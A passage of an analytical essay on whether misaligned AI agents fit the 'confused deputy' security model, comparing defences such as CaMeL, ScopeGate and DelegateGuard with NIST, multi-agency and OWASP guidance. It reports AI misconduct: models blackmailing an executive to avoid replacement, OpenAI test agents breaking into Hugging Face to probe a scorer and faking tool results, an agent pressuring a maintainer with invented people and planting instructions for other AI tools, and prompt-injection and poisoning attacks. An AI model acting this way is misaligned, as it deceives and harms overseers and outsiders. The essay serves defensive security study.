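CaMeL works well for the hijacked invoice agent. The plan for a summary fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows the result. It contains no payment step, and nothing in an invoice can add one. The plan for paying approved bills contains payments, but an account number taken from an invoice carries an untrusted label, so the policy can block the payment or require an employee's approval.

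CaMeL has tested well on security but poorly on usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also found that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but completed far fewer tasks. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, so separating the two models is not enough without the labels. CaMeL's usefulness depends partly on how well the planner plans. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks.

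All of this protection assumes a trustworthy planner. Foerster and colleagues make this explicit by assuming that the attacker can neither access nor modify it. If the planner itself is misaligned, it can respond to a request for a summary with a plan that also buys computing time. The purchase details then come from the plan rather than from an invoice. Nikolaou and colleagues' implementation labels values written directly into a plan as trusted, so a policy that checks only where the payee came from will allow the payment.

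One of their experiments shows how little the labels reveal about a bad plan. They imagined an agent that responds to security alerts and needs a person's approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. They wrote seven faulty versions of a safe plan, each breaking a different rule. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one in which an untrusted value reached a sensitive tool. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 four requests that invited a bad plan, such as one from a user in a hurry who said to skip the approval, and CaMeL caught none of them. Nikolaou and colleagues had expected this, because they chose rules that CaMeL wasn't built to check. No model in the experiment was misaligned, since the faults came from the researchers or the user. But a misaligned planner could have written the same plans, and CaMeL would have treated them the same way.

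CaMeL does give the firm one advantage over a misaligned planner, which is that the whole plan exists in writing before any of it runs. On AgentDojo, Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans averaged about 52 lines and five tool calls, which a person could read. (Their plans for using a computer averaged 213 lines and 41 calls.)

Nikolaou and colleagues automate the reading of plans with CaMeLoT, a system that works out every course a plan could take and checks each against rules such as "no isolation before approval". It caught all eleven faulty plans. It can also derive a list of permitted effects from the user's request and reject any plan that has others, so it should catch a plan that includes a purchase when the user asked only for a summary. However, a language model proposes that list, so the firm would have to trust that model, and a second copy of the planner would be a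 poor choice.

CaMeL is also more helpful when the misaligned model isn't the planner. A misaligned quarantined model has no tools, and everything it returns is labelled untrusted. CaMeL helps more, too, when a misaligned agent sends its work to another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, treats injected content that reaches an agent through a tool's output as untrusted data, even when another agent has passed it on. If the finance agent received the intake agent's messages as tool output, it would have some protection from the intake agent, whether that agent was hijacked or misaligned.

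### Checking the values in each tool call

Permission to use a tool usually allows far more than anyone intends. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a hijacked agent that is allowed to send email and so can still send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. Surapani and colleagues therefore want software to authorise each tool call when the agent makes it, based on whose authority the call uses, for what task, and through which chain of delegation.

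The simplest version checks whether the user who made the request has the right to make the call. If that user is allowed to pay invoices, the check doesn't help with either version of the invoice agent.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) proposes checking the values in the call as well. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payments company Stripe's toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked the details of a call, such as the payee, against a policy before carrying it out.

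Mellafe Zuvic's own system, ScopeGate, allows a call only if the tool is on the allowed list, the payee and similar details are on the approved lists, the amount is a real number below the ceiling, and the call carries a key that stops the same payment from going through twice. It also refuses the call if anything goes wrong during the check.

It refused all 48 of the unauthorised calls that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to test it. It also refused 29 from a language model that had 40 tries and could read the reason for each refusal. In a separate check, it let through all ten legitimate calls. These are small tests, and Mellafe Zuvic says the results cover only the attacks tried.

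ScopeGate treats the policy as trusted, and people at the firm have to write it. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even during drafting. The firm therefore couldn't ask its invoice agent to keep the list of approved suppliers up to date, which is the sort of chore people give to agents.

With such a policy in place, ScopeGate refuses payments to the attacker's account and to a computing company that isn't on the list. But if the firm already rents computing time from that company, the account is on the list, and an unwanted purchase below the ceiling goes through. A list of approved payees works best against people the firm has never dealt with, which includes most attackers, but a misaligned agent may try to buy something that one of the firm's regular suppliers sells.

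### Binding authority to a purpose

The firm could also give the agent authority for one job at a time. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. Each grant records who holds it, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go, how many more times the holder may delegate it, and whether it has been revoked. Software outside the model allows an action only if it fits the grant in every respect.

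An agent can pass on part of its authority but can never add to it. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, so a worker agent can't carry on with a task the user has cancelled.

For the summary, the firm's grant would cover only reading invoices and reporting to the employee who asked, so the software would refuse a payment whether the idea came from an attacker or the agent. This limit is stricter than ScopeGate's because it would also refuse a payment to a regular supplier.

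Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of office work, including email and contract summaries. In the most realistic test, agents using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, held conversations over several turns. The system reduced the number of runs that leaked private data from 38 to nine, out of 45 that contained an attack, and agents using it completed all 45 runs that contained no attack. All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's proper task was to post a comment that outsiders could read.

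In this design, the adapter is a trusted component that turns the user's request into the first grant. It uses templates, and in a real deployment it would also rely on the organisation's rules and the user's confirmation. Its mistakes can let attacks through. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single unnecessary outside destination to the grant, 30 of 45 previously unsuccessful attacks succeeded. If a misaligned model served as the adapter, it would set its own limits.

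Muruaga's system similarly holds an agent to a purpose declared at the start. It also forbids certain combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external email. Because Muruaga inserted the harmful calls directly, the results bear on misaligned models too. Across 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system and never with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to delete things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to tamper with things such as calendars and scheduled payments. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same kind of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event when the task also involved creating one.

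The table sets out what each defence would do at the firm if it worked as designed.

| Defence | What it trusts | Hijacked agent, asked for a summary | Misaligned agent, asked for a summary | Misaligned agent, asked to pay approved bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or marking text | The model | Usually prevents the payment | No restraint | No restraint |
| Dropping privileges | Records of who wrote the text, and the model when only staff have written to it | Prevents the payment | Prevents the purchase while invoices are in the input | No restraint if all the text comes from staff |
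| CaMeL | The planner and the policies | Prevents the payment | No restraint on the planner, unless a policy lists permitted payees | No restraint on the planner, unless a policy lists permitted payees |
| Checking the values in each call | The policy | Prevents payments to unlisted accounts | Prevents purchases from unlisted companies | Prevents purchases from unlisted companies |
| Binding authority to a purpose | The component that writes the grant | Prevents the payment | Prevents the purchase | Allows any payment that fits the grant |

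### Whether a tight cap makes the cause irrelevant

Despite the gaps in the table, there is a strong argument for using one framework for both failures. If the cap is tight enough, the firm doesn't need to know why its agent misbehaved. Mellafe Zuvic makes this argument about models that someone has tampered with before the firm installs them. Finding a hidden trigger in a model's weights is an unsolved research problem, but a tampered model and a hijacked one can both move money only by proposing a tool call, and ScopeGate treats the two calls identically. The same check would apply to a model that picked up an objective by accident in training.

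The argument is right about what a cap on authority does, and it gives firms a good reason to put their checks outside the model. But it gives weaker support for calling the misaligned agent a confused deputy. The defences that restrain this agent cap its authority, and ordinary access control does that too, without addressing confusion. Supporters can fairly answer that the concept still leads many engineers to cap authority. Mellafe Zuvic and Muruaga both describe the failures they are trying to prevent as confused deputy problems, and both ended up with controls that work whatever causes the failure.

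The larger difficulty is that a useful agent needs some authority that it could misuse. In another of Muruaga's tests, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent was permitted to take. Muruaga calls this the "alignment boundary". The system can limit which actions an agent takes and in what combinations, but it cannot ensure that a permitted action is the right one.

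Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a similar result about leaks. Suppose a grant lets an agent post comments where outsiders can read them, and the software that enforces the grant doesn't check the comments' content or length. If the software allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one that contains a secret.

The same reasoning applies to the firm's bank account. If the software checks only the payee, the amount and the stated purpose, it cannot distinguish a payment for computing time that the firm needs from one for computing time that serves only the agent's goals. Fixing every payment in advance would solve this but, as with Lampson's remedy, would leave the agent with nothing to decide.

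The firm could instead have an employee approve each payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Willison worries that users who get constant requests will start saying yes to everything. Even an attentive employee would struggle to judge the misaligned agent's requests. The payment system can show her the payee and the amount, but unless she investigates, she has only the agent's explanation of why the firm needs the computing time.

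## Whether a hijacked agent can be told from a misaligned one

A tight cap on an agent's authority limits the damage whatever made the agent misbehave. But a firm that has lost money also has to decide what to repair. If text in an invoice hijacked the agent, the firm can keep outsiders' text away from the payment tool. If the model bought computing time for an objective of its own, that repair won't help, and other copies of the model may do the same thing. The bank statement doesn't show whether the agent was hijacked or misaligned, and the agent's explanation may be invented.

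### Rerunning the agent without the suspect text

The firm can run the agent again with the suspect text removed or changed. If the agent no longer makes the payment, the text was a cause of it, but if the agent still pays, the text wasn't necessary. This tests the first clause of the 2016 definition, because an adversary controls an outcome only if changing what they supplied would change the outcome.

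Because a model's responses vary, a single rerun proves little and the firm has to compare rates. Let p₁ be the share of runs that end in a harmful payment when the original text is present, and p₀ the share when harmless text replaces it. The difference p₁ − p₀ is the extra risk that the text brings. The fraction (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ estimates how many of the harmful payments would not have happened without the text, as long as the text never prevents a payment that the agent would otherwise have made. (Epidemiologists use the same fraction to estimate how many lung cancers among smokers are due to smoking.)

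The figures in this table are invented. Each case has 100 runs with the original text and 100 with a harmless replacement.

| Case | Harmful payments with the original text | Harmful payments with harmless text | Share that depends on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear hijack: an invoice orders a payment to the attacker's account | 62 | 0 | All |
| Clear misalignment: the agent buys computing time, and the suspect text is a stationery bill | 31 | 30 | About 3%, which could be chance |
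| Mixed: the agent buys computing time, and a computing company's invoice warns that prices will double on Friday | 48 | 12 | 75% |

In the clear hijack, the firm could also leave the order in place and change only the account number. If the agent sends the money to the new account, whoever wrote the text chose where it went. Changing a detail is usually more informative than deleting a whole invoice, because deletion also changes the agent's task.

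In the mixed case, the agent sometimes buys computing time when nobody has mentioned it, so it has some tendency of its own to do this, but the warning makes the purchase four times as likely. The firm wants to explain one actual payment, but it can conclude only that the odds are about three to one that the agent would not have made it without the warning.

The number of reruns also limits what the firm can learn. If it sees no harmful payments in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%. If an agent misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, the firm would need about 30,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

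### What the test needs

Investigators need full logs, a suspect piece of text and runs they can repeat. Repeating a run is hard because each action can depend on everything that Siu and colleagues count as context, and the tools may respond differently each time. To rerun the invoice agent, the firm would have to restore the inbox, the memory and the bank balance as they were at the time, and connect the agent to a simulated bank.

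Investigators can also miss some of the suspect text. Suppose two invoices each contain an instruction to pay the same attacker. If investigators replace only one, the agent may still follow the other and look misaligned. They can guard against this by also testing the agent with all the outside text replaced at once.

A change in the rate shows only that the text influenced the agent, and such influence is often proper. A genuine reminder that a bill is overdue, for example, should affect what a payments agent does. Investigators still have to find out who wrote the text and what they asked for. This was easy in the Instagram takeovers, because the suspect text was the attacker's request. When there is no attacker, the same experiment can be badly misleading, as some well-known tests of misalignment show.

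### Blackmail without an attacker

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 leading models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model controlled a fictional company's email and had instructions to promote American competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was changing its strategy, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. In many runs the model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

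In other versions of the scenario, the models almost never resorted to blackmail when the company's plans didn't conflict with their instructions and nobody threatened to replace them. Many still did when the threat of replacement was the only pressure. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

These variations are a version of the counterfactual test, which, applied mechanically, would wrongly classify the blackmail as a hijacking. Removing the emails about the replacement mostly eliminates the blackmail, just as removing the malicious invoice eliminates a hijacking. But the emails didn't tell the model to blackmail anyone, and their fictional author wanted the opposite, so the plan came from the model.

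It is less clear whose goal the blackmail served. The model couldn't pursue its assigned goal if it was replaced, so it may have used a forbidden method to pursue that goal. The runs with a threat of replacement but no goal conflict are better evidence that the model was protecting itself, although staying in operation would have helped it pursue the assigned goal in those runs too.

Critics object that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic conceded much of this at the time. The researchers had left the model few options besides failing or causing harm, and had put the compromising facts close together, which may have hinted at how to use them. They knew of no similar behaviour in real use. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. A model's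 statement about this may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but the gap suggests that rerunning an incident may mislead investigators, since a model that recognises the rerun as a test may behave better than it did originally.

Follow-up studies, such as the one by Lynch and colleagues in 2026, have moved towards more ordinary work. Kanchi's results give the critics some support, because the competing agents interfered with each other's jobs only when the prompt listed that as an option. But there is now also evidence from agents that have harmed real organisations.

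### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had told them to. The most detailed study of their reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR's study, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

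The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives a model a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions allowed no other method. According to METR, the benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved.

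OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. Around 700 agents later joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

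Early on, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would fail any agent whose records showed it had obtained a flag improperly. Hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive this scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the records, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

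METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. It based this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

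Whether the agents pursued their assigned goal by unauthorised means or replaced it with another depends on how broadly one describes the assignment. In all three accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, so the attack looks like a forbidden way of doing what they were told. But OpenAI had asked for something narrower, a flag obtained through one particular flaw, to show whether that flaw could be exploited. An agent that wants to pass by any route has an objective that OpenAI had ruled out. Training may have strengthened that objective. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that such behaviour sometimes earned a reward.

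Some of the agents are harder to describe as pursuing any version of the assignment. Several volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that others could learn more about the scorer. One had most of its budget left when others urged it to finish early, and it eventually reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many volunteers believed they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag too soon. Still, an agent that gives up its own task to help the group has adopted an objective that nobody at OpenAI gave it.

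The agents generally knew whose permission they had. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. It found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Hardy's remedy would not have helped most of these agents, because they already knew they had no authority for what they were doing.

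### Why nobody could rerun the attack

A valuable test would have been to rerun an agent without the others' messages and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. METR had unusually good access but could not do this, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. A faithful rerun would also have required a copy of Hugging Face's systems as they were before the break-in.

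Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR obtained lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and about 7% contained tool results that the agents had faked. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were so long that METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and it could not rule out that these agents had misled it.

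Nor was there one suspect text to remove. An agent might have read hundreds of messages, each written in response to earlier ones.

One weaker comparison is the share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack, which rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that a way in worked. The messages probably drew others in, but the attack had also become easier by then. Another comparison is a separate training run in May, when an agent that couldn't find a file it needed used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it. OpenAI traces that decision to the agent's own reasoning about where the file might be. This suggests that the readiness to use other people's credentials didn't depend on encouragement from the July message board.

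OpenAI also ran a new experiment to measure how often a model compromised the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production. The rerun was useful, but it changed what the principal supplied and did not determine what the other agents' messages had contributed.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

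The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar behaviour in its August 2026 *Incident Report*. AISI had set seven models a security challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI's technical report describes this as the clearest case AISI had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

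Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are poor estimates of how often either model misbehaves, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and materials in public with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them.

AISI says the agent was acting to complete its assigned task. Its conduct is therefore closer to using unauthorised means than to pursuing a separate goal. This is clearer than in the OpenAI case, where some agents abandoned their tasks. But AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't seen a need to. The means therefore count as unauthorised only because any sensible principal would have forbidden them. AISI also couldn't say when the agent understood that its targets were real. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of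 the simulation, its conduct was partly a factual mistake, which the definition of a misaligned agent excludes.

AISI's errors provided a rough comparison. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. Some agents with a correct prompt also broke the rules, so the misconfiguration wasn't the whole cause.

The same agent also planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them. If one of those tools had obeyed, it would have been a hijacked agent and a confused deputy, with another AI agent as the attacker. Investigators who reran the tool without the planted text would have correctly diagnosed a hijacking, but they would not have learned why the text was there.

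### Poisoned models and poisoned memory

An attacker can also act long before the harm occurs. Suppose he secretly adds examples to a model's training data that make the invoice agent buy computing time from his company whenever it has to summarise more than ten invoices. When the agent makes a purchase, the inbox contains nothing from him. The firm replaces the text of each invoice in turn, the purchases continue, and the firm concludes that the agent is misaligned. If the firm instead deletes a few invoices, leaving ten or fewer, the purchases stop, although none of the deleted invoices contained an instruction.

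Nobody is directing this agent when it makes the purchase, so it counts as misaligned under the definition used here. But an outsider chose its objective and profits from it. Retraining the model without his examples and checking whether the purchases stop would reveal his role, but very few firms could do this. Siu and colleagues exclude manipulation during training from their framework. Chu includes it, and cites an attack on a model's neurons that survived the training developers use to make models behave well.

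Memory poisoning is easier to test for, if investigators know to check the agent's memory. Suppose an attacker's invoice in March states that the firm has approved automatic purchases of computing time. The agent saves this as a note about company policy, and in June it makes a purchase. Replacing the June invoices wouldn't stop the purchases, but deleting the note would. A record of where the note came from would lead investigators back to the attacker. Without that record, the agent seems to have written the note unprompted, and the purchase looks like task drift.

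Chu describes an attack of this kind in which nothing looks unusual when the agent stores the text or when it acts on it weeks later. In one study Chu cites, attackers using only ordinary queries got false entries into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. Chu also says that none of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that persist across sessions or sit in a model's weights. That seems inconsistent with the survey's own mention of a benchmark for hidden triggers in models, but the survey does appear to lack benchmarks for attacks that persist in memory.

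With both kinds of poisoning, the agent is a deputy for an outsider who is absent when it acts. The counterfactual test can still identify the outsider in principle, as long as investigators change his input at the point where he supplied it.

### A reason instead of a command

In the mixed case, the warning about Friday's prices contains no instructions for the agent, and it might be true. A human clerk who read it might mention it to a manager, and nobody would say the computing company had hijacked him.

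Suppose the warning is false and the company wrote it to set off purchases by AI agents. Both clauses of the 2016 definition then apply, because the company influenced the payment and couldn't have made it alone. But the warning works so well only because this agent already tends to acquire computing time. The firm can check this by running a different model with and without the warning. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the other model buys computing time in one run out of 100 with the warning and in none without it. The warning then adds 36 purchases per 100 runs with the original model and only one with the other, so most of the harm requires both the warning and the agent's tendency.

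Whether this agent was hijacked or misaligned has no single right answer, and more reruns won't produce one. The firm has to fix both the model and its exposure to text from outsiders. If it only blocks the company's invoices, the agent will still buy computing time in 12 runs out of 100, and some other text may provoke it further. Replacing the model alone would still let strangers look for text that provokes the new one.

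Siu and colleagues' broad definition of an instruction would cover the warning, as well as the emails in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. That seems too broad, since the executive who announced a replacement was not ordering anyone to blackmail him. It is more accurate to say that the text gave the agent an occasion to act on an objective, and then to ask whether the text's author meant it to.

### Messages from other agents

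After OpenAI's agents found the message board, they sent one another requests and assignments. METR says the agents may have taken these as instructions, and one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of the four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. In its example, an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems recognised that it shouldn't, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and gave it a six-minute deadline.

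If investigators could rerun the agent that paused, without the "GO" message, it might well stay paused, which by the test would mean it was hijacked. But the message came from another agent in the same evaluation, almost certainly a copy of the same model, and no human attacker was behind it. For the group as a whole, there was no outsider's text to remove. The same event can therefore be a hijacking of one agent and misalignment in the group.

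The agents developed a way to check who had sent a message, but not whether the sender had the right to give orders. At least 19 of them published cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, some of which told others to wait or to go ahead. Agents checked the signatures and treated them as authorisation, although no agent on the board had any authority over Hugging Face that it could pass on. Signed approvals in Safin and colleagues' pipeline had the same weakness.

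Testing the group would mean running all the agents again with no way to communicate and counting how many still tried to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended the evaluation to run under those conditions.

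## Whether the concept brings misalignment into security guidance or leaves it out

A firm that can't work out why its agent misbehaved needs precautions against both hijacking and misalignment. Government agencies and industry groups now list both as security risks. But they rarely connect misalignment with the confused deputy, and how they classify each problem affects the precautions they recommend.

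### The US request for information

In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, asked the public how to secure AI agents. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), officials divided the risks that come from putting a machine-learning model inside an agent into three categories:

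- Adversarial attacks: someone gets hostile data to the model, in training or while it works. The examples are indirect prompt injection and data poisoning.
- Backdoors: someone has deliberately built a hidden weakness into the model.
- Harm from "uncompromised models": nobody has interfered with the model, but its behaviour still threatens security. The examples are models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives".

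(Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.)

The hijacked invoice agent belongs with the adversarial attacks, and the misaligned one with the uncompromised models. NIST never uses the term "confused deputy" in the request. It treats misalignment as a security risk because misalignment can damage "confidentiality, availability, or integrity", which security staff traditionally protect. Security staff are therefore responsible for misalignment only where it does damage of that kind. An agent that slants its summaries clearly breaches integrity, because it corrupts the firm's information. The purchase of computing time is harder to classify, because the agent pays with valid credentials. It breaches integrity only if the word covers any unwanted change to the firm's accounts.

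Four days later, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* described misalignment as a source of harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The announcement also moved data poisoning from the category for adversarial data to one for insecure models. In both versions, a poisoned model counts as compromised. An invoice agent that buys computing time because an attacker poisoned its training would therefore fall outside NIST's category for misaligned models, even though nobody is directing it when it makes the purchase. NIST's categories depend on the model's history, which a firm that buys the model usually can't inspect.

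The precautions that NIST mentions address attacks more than misalignment. Training a model to resist prompt injection and ranking instructions by their source protect only against hijacking. Design patterns that use trusted models, like CaMeL, fail if the trusted model is the misaligned one. Least privilege, approvals for consequential actions and ways to undo an action help with both hijacking and misalignment. NIST names no precaution specific to a misaligned model, although it invites suggestions on every category.

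In May, NIST published an overview of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to it, commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that worries about security are holding back their adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. People who want to extend old concepts to agents could accept the last point, and so could people who think the old concepts miss something.

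### The six agencies' guidance

The fullest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published on 1 May 2026 by two American agencies and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The British agency was the NCSC, where David C had called language models inherently confusable five months earlier. The guidance sorts the risks under five headings: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

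The guidance discusses the confused deputy under privilege and defines it narrowly, as a case in which "a low-privileged user manipulates a high-privileged agent" into doing what the user couldn't do directly. The example is a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's identity.

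The example conflates two attacks. The agencies write that the attacker inherits the agent's privileges, and also that he exploits them by sending the agent carefully crafted requests. An attacker who holds the agent's credentials can use them without tricking the agent, and the company should revoke them. If he has to send requests, the agent is a confused deputy, and changing its credentials would not make it harder to trick.

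The agencies place misalignment under behaviour, which covers how agents may "act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". They describe an agent that disables security updates because its job is to maximise uptime and updates require restarts. They also warn that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", such as misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

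But the one extended example under behaviour is instead a confused deputy on the narrowest reading. A company gives an agent wide access to its devices so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. The insider had no right to delete the logs but the agent did, so checking the insider's permissions would have prevented the deletion. That check would not stop the agent that disables updates, because that agent acts without any improper request. The company could take away its permission to change update settings, but this would block only one shortcut.

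The agencies also have a heading called "Rogue agents", but they use it for agents that an attacker has compromised. Similarly, when they call an agent an insider threat, they mean one that a malicious actor is exploiting. (They also advise developers to build each agent as "a distinct principal", meaning an entity with its own cryptographic identity. This is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's use of the word than to the person an agent works for.)

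The agencies never connect the confused deputy with misalignment, but many of their recommendations apply to both. The table shows what some of these recommendations would do for the firm with the invoice agent.

| Recommendation | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs for malicious instructions | Makes the attack harder | No restraint |
| Verify the caller's identity and rights at each request | Stops a trainee who asks for a payment, but not text in an invoice | No restraint if the employee who asked for the summary may make payments |
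| Limit privileges to the task and issue credentials only when needed | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Can stop the payment | Can stop the purchase |
| Keep agents from writing to logs | Preserves the evidence | Preserves the evidence |
| Test for specification gaming during development | Little effect | May reveal the tendency before the firm uses the agent |
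| Compare the agent's active objective with an approved one | May reveal the attacker's task | Works only if the agent's real objective is visible |

The recommendation to compare objectives comes closest to examining what the agent is trying to do. The agencies want the comparison made before the agent acts, but they don't explain how to identify the agent's objective. Software such as CaMeLoT can check a written plan, but not an objective that exists only in the model's weights.

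The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy. This could work well against hijacking if the second agent never sees the attacker's text. But if it runs on the same misaligned model, it may approve the purchase for the same reason the first agent proposed it.

The guidance's most effective advice against both confused deputies and misaligned agents is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A firm that followed this would let its agent summarise invoices but never give it access to the payment tool.

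CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, left most of this detail out of the notice it sent to its subscribers. The notice mentions privilege escalation and "emergent behaviors" among the risks, but not deception. Its most concrete recommendation is to deny agents broad or unrestricted access.

### OWASP's list of agentic risks

OWASP, a project best known for its lists of common flaws in web software, released a top ten for agents in December 2025. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), illustrates the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, with hidden prompts that turn assistants into tools for stealing data. It associates the last entry, Rogue Agents, with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

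The confused deputy belongs to a different entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary of the list by the security firm Aikido, describes this abuse as the unintentional reuse, escalation or passing on of privileges between agents. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by another firm, PointGuard AI, applies the term "confused deputy" to a low-privilege agent that "relays valid-looking instructions to a high-privilege peer".

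This is what happens when the intake agent tells the finance agent to pay a false bill. If the intake agent is misaligned, the incident belongs under two entries, Rogue Agents for the intake agent and Identity and Privilege Abuse for the finance agent. A security team that used both entries would look for the bad objective and the missing check on authority. However, the invoice that hijacks a single agent would go under Agent Goal Hijack, so OWASP gives a separate name to an attack that counts as a confused deputy under the broad reading.

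NIST separates misaligned models from compromised ones, but OWASP's entry for rogue agents includes both. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes rogue agents as "compromised or misaligned agents" that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, the entry concerns what an agent does after it diverges from its purpose, whether or not an intrusion caused the divergence. This broad definition suits a firm that has to contain an agent before it knows the cause, but is less helpful afterwards, when the firm has to decide whether to replace the model or block a supplier's email. Engineers who use these documents together also have to remember that the six agencies use "rogue" only for compromised agents.

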